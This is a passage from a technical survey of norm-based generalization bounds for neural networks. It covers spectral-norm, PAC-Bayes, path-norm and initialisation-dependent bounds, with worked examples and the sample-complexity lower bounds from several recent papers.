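Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, avoid this by peeling one unit at a time. A unit that reads only k outputs of the layer below needs a bound on only k signed sums, and a vector of k sums is at most √k times as long as its largest entry. After L steps the argument ends at a single pixel instead of the whole image. Let ρ be the product of the filter norms, k_l the filter size in layer l, k the largest filter size and b the largest size of a pixel. Their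 bound is then at most

R ≤ (ρ/√n) · (1 + √(2L ln(2k))) · b√(k_1 × … × k_L)

Take an input of 2^L pixels and filters that each read two neighbouring values without overlap, so that the layers form a binary tree. The number of patches halves at each layer, and treating the layers as full matrices adds a factor of 2^(L(L−1)/4) to the bound. For ten layers and 1,024 pixels, this is about 5.9 million. The new bound instead contains √(2^L) times the size of one pixel. If no pixel is much brighter than the rest, this is about the length B of the whole image, so the factor of 5.9 million disappears. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes several other convolutional bounds that exploit the same structure at the first layer, and these depend on the largest norm of an input patch rather than the norm of the full input.

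The bound of Galanti and colleagues holds even if every patch has its own filter. They take this as a sign that sparse connections, rather than weight sharing, are critical to the success of convolutional networks. The inference is weak, because an upper bound that ignores weight sharing can't show that sharing doesn't help.

They also trained a network of about 247,000 weights, with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, to separate two classes of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. They held the norm of every layer but the last at 0.1 and applied weight decay to the last. With more than 10,000 training examples, ρ/√n fell below 1, and ρ stayed bounded as n grew. But the full bound multiplies ρ/√n by factors for filter size, depth and pixel size. The filter-size factor alone is √(9⁴) = 81 for the four layers of 3-by-3 filters, so the full guarantee was probably still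 vacuous. Galanti and colleagues say that their bounds are not practical in general.

### What a norm limit rules out

Limiting the norms reduces the set of functions that networks can represent. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, cite a 2018 result that ReLU networks under certain weight constraints cannot approximate even the absolute value function. They then measure how much a norm limit reduces accuracy in approximating smooth functions in general. For each layer, they take the largest sum of absolute weights into any unit, and they require the product of these sums over all layers to be at most K. This is the same kind of norm as Bartlett's, not the Frobenius norm. The target functions are defined on the cube [0, 1]^d and have smoothness r, meaning roughly that their derivatives up to order r are at most 1.

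For a broad family of activation functions, Maiale and colleagues construct networks of width m whose error is at most C₁m^(−r/d) + C₂/K, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The network must be deep enough, and K must be at least proportional to m. Because of the C₂/K term, widening the network while holding K fixed does not guarantee that the error goes to zero.

Their lower bound turns the Rademacher argument around. Place n points on a grid in the cube. A smooth function can have a small bump at each point, up or down as the random signs demand, and the bumps can have height of order n^(−r/d). The smooth functions thus have complexity of at least that order, while the networks have complexity of at most about K√(L/n). If the networks could approximate every smooth function closely, the two complexities would have to be close too. When d > 2r the bumps shrink more slowly than the networks' complexity,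 and choosing the n that makes the gap largest shows that for some smooth function the error is at least of order

(K²L)^(−r/(d−2r))

With the Frobenius bound in place of the one for row sums, the same argument gives the same exponent for M.

In ten dimensions with r = 1, the exponent is −1/4, so halving this lower limit on the error at fixed depth requires K to grow 16-fold. The complexity bound grows by the same factor, and offsetting that takes 256 times as many examples. In 100 dimensions, K would have to grow by a factor of 2⁴⁹. These figures are for the hardest smooth function and for accuracy at every point of the cube, while a classifier only has to get the sign right on typical inputs. A norm-based bound can therefore be useful only for tasks where some network of small norm separates the classes with a large margin.

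## Spectral-norm bounds from covering numbers and weight perturbations

The Frobenius bounds grow tenfold with every 100-by-100 identity layer, although such a layer does not change the network's output. Spectral-norm bounds multiply only the spectral norms, so the identity contributes a factor of 1. Other measures of a layer's size enter through a sum over the layers. Two proofs of such bounds appeared in 2017, one that counts distinguishable networks and one that adds random noise to the weights.

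### The spectral complexity

Let s_l be the spectral norm of W_l. For each layer, fix a reference matrix V_l of the same shape before seeing the data. Let b_l be the (2,1) norm of W_l − V_l, which is the sum of the lengths of its rows. Each row holds the weights into one unit. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), for example, has rows of length 3 and √41, so its (2,1) norm is about 9.40, against a Frobenius norm of 7.07 and a spectral norm of 6.71. The spectral complexity is

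R = s_1 s_2 … s_L × ( Σ_l (b_l/s_l)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

(R on its own always means this number, and R(F) is still the Rademacher complexity of a class F.)

The main theorem of Bartlett and colleagues covers ReLU networks with any number of classes. For inputs of length at most B, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ, every network and every γ > 0 satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + Õ( RB ln m / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) )

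where m is the largest of the input dimension, the layer widths and the number of classes, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. Depth and width appear only in logarithms and inside R.

The product s_1 … s_L bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. If two inputs are a distance t apart, the first layer maps them to points at most s_1 t apart, and the ReLU never increases a distance. Each later layer i likewise multiplies the distance by at most s_i, so the final outputs are at most s_1 … s_L t apart.

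The second factor corrects for how many directions each layer uses. With reference matrices of zero, the ratio b_l/s_l is at least 1. It equals 1 when only one unit in the layer has non-zero weights, and it reaches its maximum of m in an m-by-m layer when the weight matrix is orthogonal. If all L layers have the same ratio, the factor is L^(3/2) times that ratio.

A nonzero reference matrix helps when one can roughly guess the trained weights. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input, so the natural reference is the identity matrix. A layer that stays close to the identity then contributes almost nothing to the sum, whereas with a zero reference its ratio would be about m.

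### Counting networks with covers

The proof uses covering numbers to bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of ramp losses in the margin lemma. A cover of a set at scale ε is a finite list of points such that every member of the set is within ε of one of them, and the covering number N(ε) is the length of the shortest such list. Here each member of the set is a table of outputs, with one row for each training input, and the distance between two tables is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

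The argument starts with a single layer. Let X be the matrix of its inputs, ‖X‖ the square root of the sum of X's squared entries, and b a limit on the layer's (2,1) norm. Every possible output matrix is a weighted sum of simpler matrices. Each of these is zero except in one column, which is a column of X scaled to length 1 and given a plus or minus sign. There are at most 2m² of them, and their weights add up to at most b‖X‖.

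The next step is a lemma due to Maurey. Draw k elementary tables at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and average them. After rescaling by the total weight, the average equals the true output table in expectation, with an expected squared error of at most b²‖X‖²/k. At least one draw must do as well as the expectation, so k = b²‖X‖²/ε² tables are enough for an error of ε. The number of possible draws is at most (2m²)^k, which gives

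ln N(ε) ≤ (b²‖X‖²/ε²) · ln(2m²), with k rounded up to a whole number

Schapire and colleagues used the same idea when they replaced a vote of many trees with a small random committee. If b‖X‖ = 10, ε = 1 and m = 100, then k = 100 and the logarithm of the covering number is at most about 990. If a list allowed just two values for each of the layer's 10,000 weights, the logarithm of its length would be about 6,900.

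To cover a whole network, Bartlett and colleagues approximate the first layer's output, pass the approximation through the ReLU, cover the second layer on these approximate inputs, and continue upwards. Layer l multiplies the error it receives by at most s_l and adds an error ε_l, so the final error is at most the sum over l of ε_l s_{l+1} … s_L. The sizes of the layers' covers multiply, so their logarithms add. Since the inputs to layer l have size at most ‖X‖ s_1 … s_{l−1}, its cover is larger when the layers below it have large spectral norms.

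One choice remains, which is how much of the total error ε each layer may cause. If layer l causes a fraction α_l of it, the logarithm of the network's covering number is at most

(‖X‖² ln(2m²)/ε²) · (s_1 … s_L)² · Σ_l (b_l/s_l)²/α_l²

The fractions must add up to 1, and the sum is smallest when α_l is proportional to (b_l/s_l)^(2/3). It then equals the cube of Σ_l (b_l/s_l)^(2/3), which explains the odd exponents in the spectral complexity. The result is

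ln N(ε) ≤ ‖X‖² R² ln(2m²)/ε²

The reference matrices V_l do not enlarge the cover, because one covers the tables produced by W_l − V_l and shifts every element of that cover by the known contribution of V_l.

It remains to turn covering numbers into Rademacher complexity. A finite list of N vectors of length at most r can match random signs only to the extent of r√(2 ln N), so a single cover already gives a bound. But a coarse cover leaves a large approximation error, and a fine one is long. The best compromise shrinks only like n^(−1/4). Dudley's formula uses covers at every scale. It approximates each function coarsely, then adds a correction from a cover twice as fine, and so on. Each correction is short and comes from a finite list. For functions with values between 0 and 1, this gives

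R(F) ≤ 4a/√n + (12/n) · ∫ √(ln N(ε)) dε, with the integral running from a to √n, for any a > 0

Here √(ln N(ε)) has the form C/ε, whose integral is C times a logarithm. Taking a = 1/n gives the rate 1/√n, up to a factor of ln n. The ramp and the margin multiply C by 2/γ. Finally, Bartlett and colleagues repeat the argument over a grid of margins and norm limits, so the theorem holds for all networks at once.

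They also proved that any bound of this kind must contain the product of spectral norms. If the only limit on the networks is that this product is at most r, the Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times r‖X‖/n. (The printed statement omits the division by n.) This lower bound comes from linear functions and does not involve the correction factor, so it leaves open whether R is larger than necessary.

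### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound with a shorter proof. It rests on PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average error of a randomly drawn classifier. Before seeing the data, one fixes a probability distribution P over the weights, called the prior. After training, one may choose any other distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

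average test error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P. If P is Gaussian noise around zero with standard deviation σ in every direction, and Q is the same noise around the trained weights, the KL divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². More noise therefore makes the bound smaller, but too much noise changes the predictions, and the margin determines how much noise can be added before that happens.

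Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every class score by less than γ/4 on every input of length at most B. The gap between two scores then changes by less than γ/2. A training point whose margin was above γ still has a margin above γ/2. A new input that the original network gets wrong has a margin of at most 0, so with noise its margin stays below γ/2. Applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to the event "margin at most γ/2" therefore gives a guarantee for the original network without noise:

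test error ≤ (share of training points with margin at most γ) + 4√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

To find out how much noise is allowed, Neyshabur and colleagues follow it through the layers. Let U_l be the noise added to W_l, and suppose its spectral norm is at most s_l/L. Each layer stretches the change it receives by at most (1 + 1/L)s_l and adds a change of its own. Over L layers the factors 1 + 1/L multiply to at most e, about 2.72, and the output changes by at most

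e · B · s_1 … s_L · Σ_l ‖U_l‖/s_l

where ‖U_l‖ is the spectral norm. Because the network is homogeneous, one can rescale the layers so that all spectral norms equal the same number β without changing the function. With probability at least 1/2, all the noise matrices have spectral norm at most σ√(2m ln(4Lm)). Setting the change in the output to γ/4 gives

σ = γ / ( 42 L B β^(L−1) √(m ln(4Lm)) )

A large product of spectral norms, a small margin or a wide layer all force the noise to be small. Inserting this σ into the KL divergence gives a complexity term of order

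√( B² L² m ln(Lm) · (s_1 … s_L)² · Σ_l ‖W_l‖_F²/s_l² / (γ² n) )

where ‖W_l‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The prior must not depend on the data, while σ depends on β and hence on the trained weights. The proof handles this with a fixed grid of about L·n^(1/(2L)) values for β, which is only 15 for five layers and 50,000 examples.

Up to logarithms, this bound is never better than the covering bound. The sum of m row lengths is at most √m times the Frobenius norm, and the other difference between the formulas also makes the covering bound smaller. The two bounds agree when all rows have the same length and all layers have the same norms. In the first version of their paper, Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of all absolute weights in place of the (2,1) norm, and then either bound could be smaller. They also used that version to normalise the AlexNet margins, but report that changing the norm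 made a negligible difference. The noise argument is still useful because it is easy to modify, for instance by choosing a different noise distribution.

### Five orthogonal layers

Suppose a network has five layers, each with a 100-by-100 orthogonal weight matrix, and B = γ = 1. Each matrix has spectral norm 1 because orthogonal matrices preserve length. Its rows all have length 1, so its (2,1) norm is 100 and its Frobenius norm is √100 = 10. A margin of 1 is close to the largest possible, because the network's output is never longer than its input.

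The product of the Frobenius norms is 10⁵. The product of the spectral norms is 1, and with reference matrices of zero the spectral complexity is

R = (5 × 100^(2/3))^(3/2) = 5^(3/2) × 100 ≈ 1,118

Without its logarithm, the numerator of the noise bound is √(5² × 100 × 5 × 100), also about 1,118. Both complexity terms are therefore about 1,118/√n, and they stay above 1 until n reaches 1.25 million.

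The table gives, for different depths, the number of examples at which each bound first drops to 1, again without constants and logarithms. The last column is for the classical bound based on the number of weights, which is of order √(L²m²/n) for ReLU networks.

| Layers L | Frobenius bound, L·m^L | Both spectral bounds, L³m² | Counting weights, L²m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
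| 3 | 3 million | 270,000 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 1.25 million | 250,000 |
| 10 | 10²¹ | 10 million | 1 million |

The Frobenius column uses the bound for a single output, and further outputs can only enlarge the class. The spectral bounds avoid the exponential growth with depth, but in this example they are worse than counting weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that orthogonal layers are the extreme case. If all layers are alike and the margin is as large as possible, their bound beats the classical one only when (‖W_l‖_F/s_l)², roughly the number of directions in which a layer acts strongly, is well below m/L. For five layers of width 100, this number would have to be well below 20, but it is 100 for an orthogonal layer. Norm-based bounds of this type therefore help only if training produces layers with a few dominant directions.

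The constants greatly increase the number of examples the bounds require. With those in the lemma that Bartlett and colleagues state for fixed norm limits, the complexity term falls to 1 only at about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples. For the noise bound, the standard deviation σ is about 0.00017, while a typical weight in these layers is about 0.1, and the guarantee needs about 1.3 × 10¹¹ examples. Neither proof tries to optimise its constants, so we can infer little from these numbers about what the best possible theorem would give. How the bounds behave for trained networks, including how they grow with n, is covered later.

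### Unequal noise and low-rank layers

The noise argument treats all weights alike, although a network is usually far more sensitive to some changes in its weights than to others. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* allows a different amount of noise in each direction. It describes the sensitivity by a matrix A chosen so that weight noise u changes the outputs by at most ‖Au‖. Minimising an upper bound on the KL divergence then gives the best noise in closed form. A direction in which A stretches by a factor a gets the variance

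σ² / (1 + 65 ‖θ‖² a²/γ²)

where θ is the vector of all weights, so sensitive directions get less noise.

The gain from this depends on A. The simplest choice gives all directions within a layer the same sensitivity, and the width factor m ln(Lm) in the bound then becomes m². For five layers of width 100, the bound requires about 16 times as many examples. It is worse because the proof now controls the total size of the noise rather than its spectral norm.

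A low-rank choice of A looks much better because a network with K classes has only K outputs. To first order, a change in one layer's weights can affect those outputs only through K directions. The framework adds noise freely in all other directions, and the width factor shrinks to K. With 1,000 units per layer and 10 classes, this would make that factor 100 times smaller, ignoring logarithms.

The proof of the low-rank version has gaps, however. It replaces the change in the output by its first-order approximation and drops the remainder, even though the method makes the noise as large as the margin allows. It also takes the K directions from the gradient at a single input, but the condition on the noise must hold for all inputs, and the gradient of a ReLU network varies with the input. A related version for convolutional layers treats the ReLU as if it commuted with the Fourier transform,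 which it does not. The improvement from m to K is therefore better read as a heuristic for now.

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* starts from the covering argument and exploits low rank in the weight matrices themselves. Training may produce such weights, because weight decay favours low rank in deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs, and experiments have found similar tendencies in networks with ReLUs. In a linear network, the smallest sum of squared weights that L layers need to produce a given matrix is L times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. (The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions.) With 20 layers, this minimum is 21.4 for a matrix with a single nonzero singular value of 2, and 40 for a matrix with two singular values of 1.

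The proof splits each weight matrix at a threshold τ on its singular values. The part above τ has low rank, so it has few free parameters and can be covered by parameter counting. The part below τ has a small Frobenius norm, so a small norm-based cover is enough. A number p between 0 and 2, which can be chosen separately for each layer after training, sets the balance between parameter counting and norms. At p = 0 the bound depends on the number of parameters, and as p rises it depends more on norms.

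If all layers have rank r, the choice p = 0 gives a sample complexity of order L²mr, compared with L²m² for counting all the weights. If each layer in the earlier example keeps only 5 singular values of 1 and the other 95 are set to zero, the spectral bounds require up to 62,500 examples and the rank-based bound about 12,500. The advantage grows when the product of spectral norms is much larger than the margin. If we double every weight matrix and the margin is still 1, the spectral figure rises by a factor of 1,024, to 64 million. The rank-based figure changes only by a logarithmic factor, because at p = 0 the product of spectral norms appears only inside logarithms.

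The method gains nothing over counting weights for the original orthogonal layers, because those layers have full rank. The paper lists other limits. Experiments mostly find that the layers' outputs have low rank, which is closely related to having low-rank weights but not the same. Small networks do not always have low-rank weights. The bounds are still vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised. Another 2025 bound based on rank, by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio, has fewer logarithmic factors but multiplies the result by C^L, where C is at least about 11. For five layers, that factor is at least about 160,000.

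### Why a spectral-norm limit alone is not enough

All these refinements keep some correction for width or rank next to the product of spectral norms. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that ReLU networks cannot do without one. They studied networks f(x) = w·[Wx]₊ with m hidden units and limited only the length of w, by r, and the spectral norm of W, by s. If the input dimension is large enough, these networks can produce every labelling, with every output at least ε above or below a common threshold, on a number of points of order

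(r s B/ε)² · m

Learning with such a class, without assumptions about the data distribution, requires at least on the order of this many examples. This lower bound grows in proportion to the width even when the norms stay fixed.

Golowich and colleagues had already found a factor of √m in the Rademacher complexity of the outputs. This complexity grows with the range of the outputs, which may not matter for a bounded loss such as the error rate. The result of Vardi and colleagues instead concerns the fat-shattering dimension, which gives a direct lower bound on the number of examples needed, and it holds for ordinary ReLU networks with a single output.

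Applying a nonlinearity to each entry of a matrix can greatly increase its spectral norm. For example, an m-by-m matrix with random entries of +1/√m and −1/√m has a spectral norm that stays below a constant however large m is, because the signs largely cancel. Replacing every entry by its absolute value, which two ReLUs can compute, raises the spectral norm to √m. The columns keep their lengths but now all point in the same direction. In a network, the columns correspond to the hidden outputs for different training inputs, so an output unit can respond strongly to all of them at once. This cannot happen in a linear network, where the number of examples needed does not depend on m.

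Bounding the Frobenius norm of W is enough to give a guarantee that does not depend on width. Vardi and colleagues proved this for one hidden layer and any activation function of bounded slope, whereas the earlier peeling results needed homogeneous activations. The Frobenius norm of W is at most √m times its spectral norm, so the Frobenius bound needs at most about (r s B/ε)² · m examples. This matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms, so for one hidden layer the Frobenius bound is nearly the best possible even for networks limited only in spectral norm. The spectral bounds are looser in this setting, and need on the order of m² examples instead of m when the hidden layer is orthogonal.

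Bounding the spectral norm is enough in two other cases. The first is when the activation function is smooth enough that the coefficients of its power series shrink quickly, as with polynomials, the error function and suitably smoothed versions of the ReLU. The guarantee then does not depend on width, because the lower bound needs an activation function with a kink at zero, such as the ReLU. For activation functions that are simple powers, such as the square, this result extends to deeper networks. The second case is a convolutional network with one hidden layer, followed by either a linear output layer or max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value. Each filter applies the same weights to many patches of the input, so the weight matrix cannot take the random form that the lower bound requires.

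## Path norms and distance from the starting weights

Most of the bounds so far measure the size of each layer separately and multiply the results. But a layer can be large in a direction that has no effect on the next layer's output, and the path norm takes this into account. The random starting weights also count towards each layer's size, although they carry no information about the data. Measuring how far the weights have moved from their starting values removes this contribution.

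### Summing over paths

A path runs from one input coordinate through the hidden units to an output. The path norm is the sum, over all paths, of the absolute value of the product of the weights along the path. For a two-layer network with one output, this is the sum over hidden units j of |aⱼ| times the sum of the absolute weights into unit j, where aⱼ is the unit's output weight.

The network f(x) = [x]₊ − [−x]₊ has two paths, each with product 1, so its path norm is 2. If we multiply the weight into the first hidden unit by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10, the function and the path norm stay the same, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. But the Frobenius norms of the two layers change from √2 and √2 to √101 and √1.01, and their product rises from 2 to 10.1. With a factor c in place of 10, the product is c + 1/c, which grows without bound as c increases. By contrast, rescaling a whole layer,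 as in the earlier example, leaves the product unchanged.

The path norm is never larger than the product of the layer norms, where the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights into any of its units. Bartlett limited this quantity by A in 1996. To prove the inequality, let p(v) be the sum, over all paths from the inputs to unit v, of the product of the absolute weights along the path. Then p(v) is the sum, over the units u that feed into v, of the absolute weight from u to v times p(u). This is at most the sum of absolute weights into v times the largest p(u) in the layer below. Since p is 1 at every input, repeating this step up to the output bounds the path norm by the product of the layer norms.

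The path norm equals the product of the layer norms if the absolute weights into every hidden unit sum to 1. Any ReLU network can be rescaled into this form unit by unit, as long as no hidden unit has only zero incoming weights. The path norm is therefore the smallest value the product can take over all rescalings. The gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. The network outputs zero everywhere and its path norm is 0, but the product of its layer norms is a million.

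A ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier in which some connections skip over layers, has about 10⁵³ paths, according to *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026). No computer can list them, but a single forward pass can sum the products of the absolute weights along every path. If every weight is replaced by its absolute value and the input is all ones, the outputs add up to this sum. No value in the modified network is negative, so every ReLU passes its input on unchanged and every path contributes its full product.

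Max-pooling units need one correction, because a unit with two inputs of 1 outputs 1, while the path norm counts both paths. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) proved in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* that the method works if one first replaces the maximum by a sum. *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computation took 15 milliseconds for a ResNet-18.

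Weight decay on a two-layer network indirectly penalises a variant of the path norm, Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖uⱼ‖, which measures the weights into each hidden unit by their Euclidean length instead of their absolute sum. Since ‖uⱼ‖² + aⱼ² is at least 2|aⱼ|‖uⱼ‖, with equality when ‖uⱼ‖ = |aⱼ|, the smallest sum of squared weights over all rescalings is exactly twice this variant. One can also penalise this variant directly, and *Shallow ReLUˢ Networks in Lᵖ-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) bounds the error of two-layer networks trained this way on smooth target functions with noisy labels.

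### A path-norm bound for a network trained on ImageNet

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* already gave a path-norm bound in 2015, with a factor that doubled at each layer. Barron and Klusowski removed the doubling in 2019, but only for fully connected networks. Gonon and colleagues extended the result to networks with skip connections, max-pooling, offsets (apart from those on pooling units) and several outputs. For k classes and max-pooling over groups of q units, their bound for networks of path norm at most r is

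expected test error ≤ (expected share of training points with margin at most γ) + (8bC/√n) · r/γ

where b is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate, or 1 if that is larger, and

C = √( L ln(5q) + ln(2.5(d + 1)k) )

This is close to the bound of Golowich and colleagues for limited row sums, with the path norm r in place of A^L. The proof again peels inside an exponential. It first rescales the network so that the absolute weights into each hidden unit sum to 1, because a limit on the path norm alone allows any single weight to be huge. It then removes units one at a time instead of layer by layer, because skip connections cross layers.

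Because their theorem covers standard architectures, Gonon and colleagues could evaluate the bound on ImageNet, which has about 1.27 million training images in 1,000 classes. For a ResNet-18, 4bC/√n is 0.088. The bound for the cross-entropy loss is this number times √2 times the path norm, so it is informative only if the path norm is at most about 10. The standard pretrained ResNet-18 has a path norm of 1.3 × 10³⁰. The margin version is also uninformative, because the largest margin on the training set is only about 30. For ResNets with 34 to 152 layers, the path norm was too large for 32-bit arithmetic, which overflows at about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

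Gonon and colleagues then tried to shrink the path norm by removing weights, since setting a weight to zero removes all the paths through it. They repeatedly removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each convolutional layer and 10% in the last layer, reset the others to the values they had after five epochs of training, and trained again. After 19 rounds, with about 1.4% of the convolutional weights left, the path norm had fallen to about 10¹⁷. The pruned networks were more accurate on test images than the full one for the first 11 rounds, and far better than guessing after 19. A large path norm is therefore not necessary for good accuracy, but the bound was still about 16 orders of magnitude too large.

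The bound is loose mainly because it assumes the worst case, in which an input activates every path and all contributions have the same sign. In the tiny network, any non-zero input activates only one of the two paths, so the slope is 1 while the path norm is 2. In a ResNet, the same effect occurs over a huge number of paths. The square root of the sum of squared path products, which grows much more slowly with the number of paths, was only 250 for the ResNet-18. Gonon and colleagues suggest looking for bounds based on it, although it too reached 8.9 × 10¹⁰ at 152 layers.

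These numbers date from 2023 and 2024, and later work on paths has obtained better ones for smaller networks by a different method. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, start from the PAC-Bayes bound, whose main term is the KL divergence between two distributions over the weights. Rescaling a unit can make this divergence arbitrarily large without changing the function the network computes. They proved that the bound still holds if the divergence is taken between the distributions of the path products and the weights' signs instead, and that this never increases the divergence.

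Nobody has a general formula for that smaller divergence, so Rouchouse and colleagues compute an upper limit on it by searching for the best rescaling of the weights. In their experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, this typically cut the divergence to a quarter and the bound to about half. Some bounds fell from above 1 to below 1. The bounds apply to the average error of networks with noise in their weights, not directly to the trained network.

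Rescaling also affects training, because gradient descent generally follows different trajectories from two rescaled versions of the same network. Lebeurrier and colleagues used this to speed up training. They rescaled the starting weights by a criterion based on the path products and reached the same accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 1.5 times fewer epochs. The path norm at the end of training can therefore depend on how the starting weights are scaled, even though this scaling doesn't change the function at the start.

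### Distance from the starting weights

The distance from initialisation is the norm of the difference between the trained weights and their random starting values, usually the Frobenius norm ‖W − W⁰‖_F for a layer that starts at W⁰. In a wide network it can be far smaller than the norm of the weights. Suppose each of the m hidden units of a two-layer network starts with a random weight vector of length about 1. The starting matrix then has Frobenius norm √m, or 512 for m = 2¹⁸. In the kernel regime each unit moves by only about 1/√m, so the squared movements add up to about 1 and the whole matrix moves by about 1, whatever the width. (The distance can also grow with the number of training examples, which matters when we come to how the bounds behave in practice.)

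If a linear function has weights w = w⁰ + v, where w⁰ are the starting weights, the agreement of w·x with random signs is the sum of a part from w⁰ and a part from v. The part from w⁰ averages to zero because w⁰ is fixed, so the complexity depends only on the length of v.

This doesn't work so simply for ReLU networks, because peeling relies on homogeneity. The length of u factors out of [u·x]₊, but the length of v doesn't factor out of [(u⁰ + v)·x]₊. The covering bound of Bartlett and colleagues allows a reference matrix, but it sums the distances of the rows from that reference. If m units each move by 1/√m, the sum is √m, so the bound again depends on the width.

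The distance between two networks can also be measured by the sum of the absolute differences between their path products. Gonon and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that if corresponding weights have the same signs, the networks' outputs differ by at most this sum on inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1. The condition on signs is necessary, because the networks [x]₊ and −[−x]₊ each have one path with product 1 but compute different functions. This distance also leads to a generalisation bound, but a looser one than the bound Gonon and colleagues derived from the path norm itself.

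### What a non-zero start costs

How much the starting weights matter depends on the function applied after the weight matrix. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, first studied functions f(Wx), where f is any fixed function of the whole vector Wx with slope at most 1. Inputs have length at most 1, and W lies within Frobenius distance r of the starting weights W⁰. For an ordinary linear function, about r²/ε² examples are enough to reach accuracy ε.

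With W⁰ = 0, the number of examples needed is also independent of the size of W, but it is exponential in r²/ε², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The squared singular values of W sum to at most r², so at most r²/ε² of them exceed ε. Ignoring the rest changes the output by at most ε and leaves a function of at most r²/ε² variables. For r = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is up to 100 variables. The upper bound then covers all functions of that many variables with slope at most 1, which takes exponentially many examples. Magen and Shamir also proved a lower bound of the same exponential form, so a better proof could not remove the exponential dependence.

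As a corollary, they obtained a bound for deep networks that requires a limit on the Frobenius norm of the first layer but only on the spectral norm of each later layer. Depth and width do not appear in the bound, but it too is exponential.

With a non-zero W⁰, no bound independent of size exists, even when r = 1 and W⁰ has a spectral norm of only 2√2·ε. For any number N of inputs, Magen and Shamir constructed a W⁰ that maps each input to a vector identifying it. For each possible labelling of the N inputs, they then made a small change to W⁰ that adds the same code for that labelling to every output. A fixed function f computes each input's label from its identifying vector and the code. The class can therefore produce every labelling of N inputs with margin ε, and N can be arbitrarily large if the matrix is large enough.

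Learning is still possible. If the loss is a convex function of Wx with slope at most 1, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent over n examples finds a matrix whose expected loss is within r/√n of the best in the class, whatever the size of W and the starting point. Magen and Shamir proved that the class can still label arbitrarily many points in every way when f is convex. Uniform convergence therefore fails, and no bound of the kind in the previous sections can explain why the problem is learnable.

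Real networks apply their activation function to each coordinate separately, so the construction above does not work for them. For one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, Magen and Shamir proved a bound that does not depend on width or input dimension and grows only polynomially in r, 1/ε and the spectral norm of W⁰. They left open whether the bound extends to non-smooth activation functions, such as the ReLU, and to deeper networks with non-zero starting weights.

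### A bound below 1 for wide two-layer networks

Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combined the path norm with the distance from initialisation. Their bound covers one hidden layer and any activation function of limited slope, including the ReLU, at the price of a logarithm of the width. For one output, they measure a network by

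κ = Σⱼ |aⱼ| · ‖uⱼ − uⱼ⁰‖

where uⱼ⁰ is the starting weight vector of unit j. This is the variant of the path norm that appeared in the link to weight decay, with the distance moved in place of the length. It is never larger than the length of the output weight vector a times the Frobenius distance ‖W − W⁰‖_F, and it can be much smaller. If all output weights are 1/√m and only one unit moves, by a distance t, the product is t but κ is t/√m. For m = 2¹⁸ this is 512 times smaller.

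Consider the networks whose output weights have length at most r_a and whose hidden weights stay within a fixed Frobenius distance of the start. For ReLU networks and inputs of length at most B, the bound on their Rademacher complexity is at most

(r_a/n) · √( Σᵢ Σⱼ [uⱼ⁰·xᵢ]₊² ) + (2 + √5 + c_m) · κB/√n

Here κ stands for its largest value in the class, and c_m grows like √(ln m). The first term is the complexity of a network whose hidden layer stays at its starting values and only the output weights change. The second term is the complexity added by the hidden layer's movement. At n = 13,007 and B = 1, the factor that multiplies κ is about 0.106 for 64 hidden units and 0.138 for 2¹⁸ units. This 4,096-fold increase in width raises the factor by only about 30%, whereas a factor of √m would grow 64-fold.

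Instead of using homogeneity, the proof sorts the units by how far they moved. Units that moved less than a small threshold contribute little. For each of the others, the proof divides the change in the unit's output by the distance it moved, and groups the distances into ranges, each with an upper limit twice that of the one before. Within one range, the complexity of these ratios is at most 2B/√n. The proof must then cover all m units and the few ranges at once, but the bound depends only logarithmically on the number of alternatives, as with the list of norm limits earlier.

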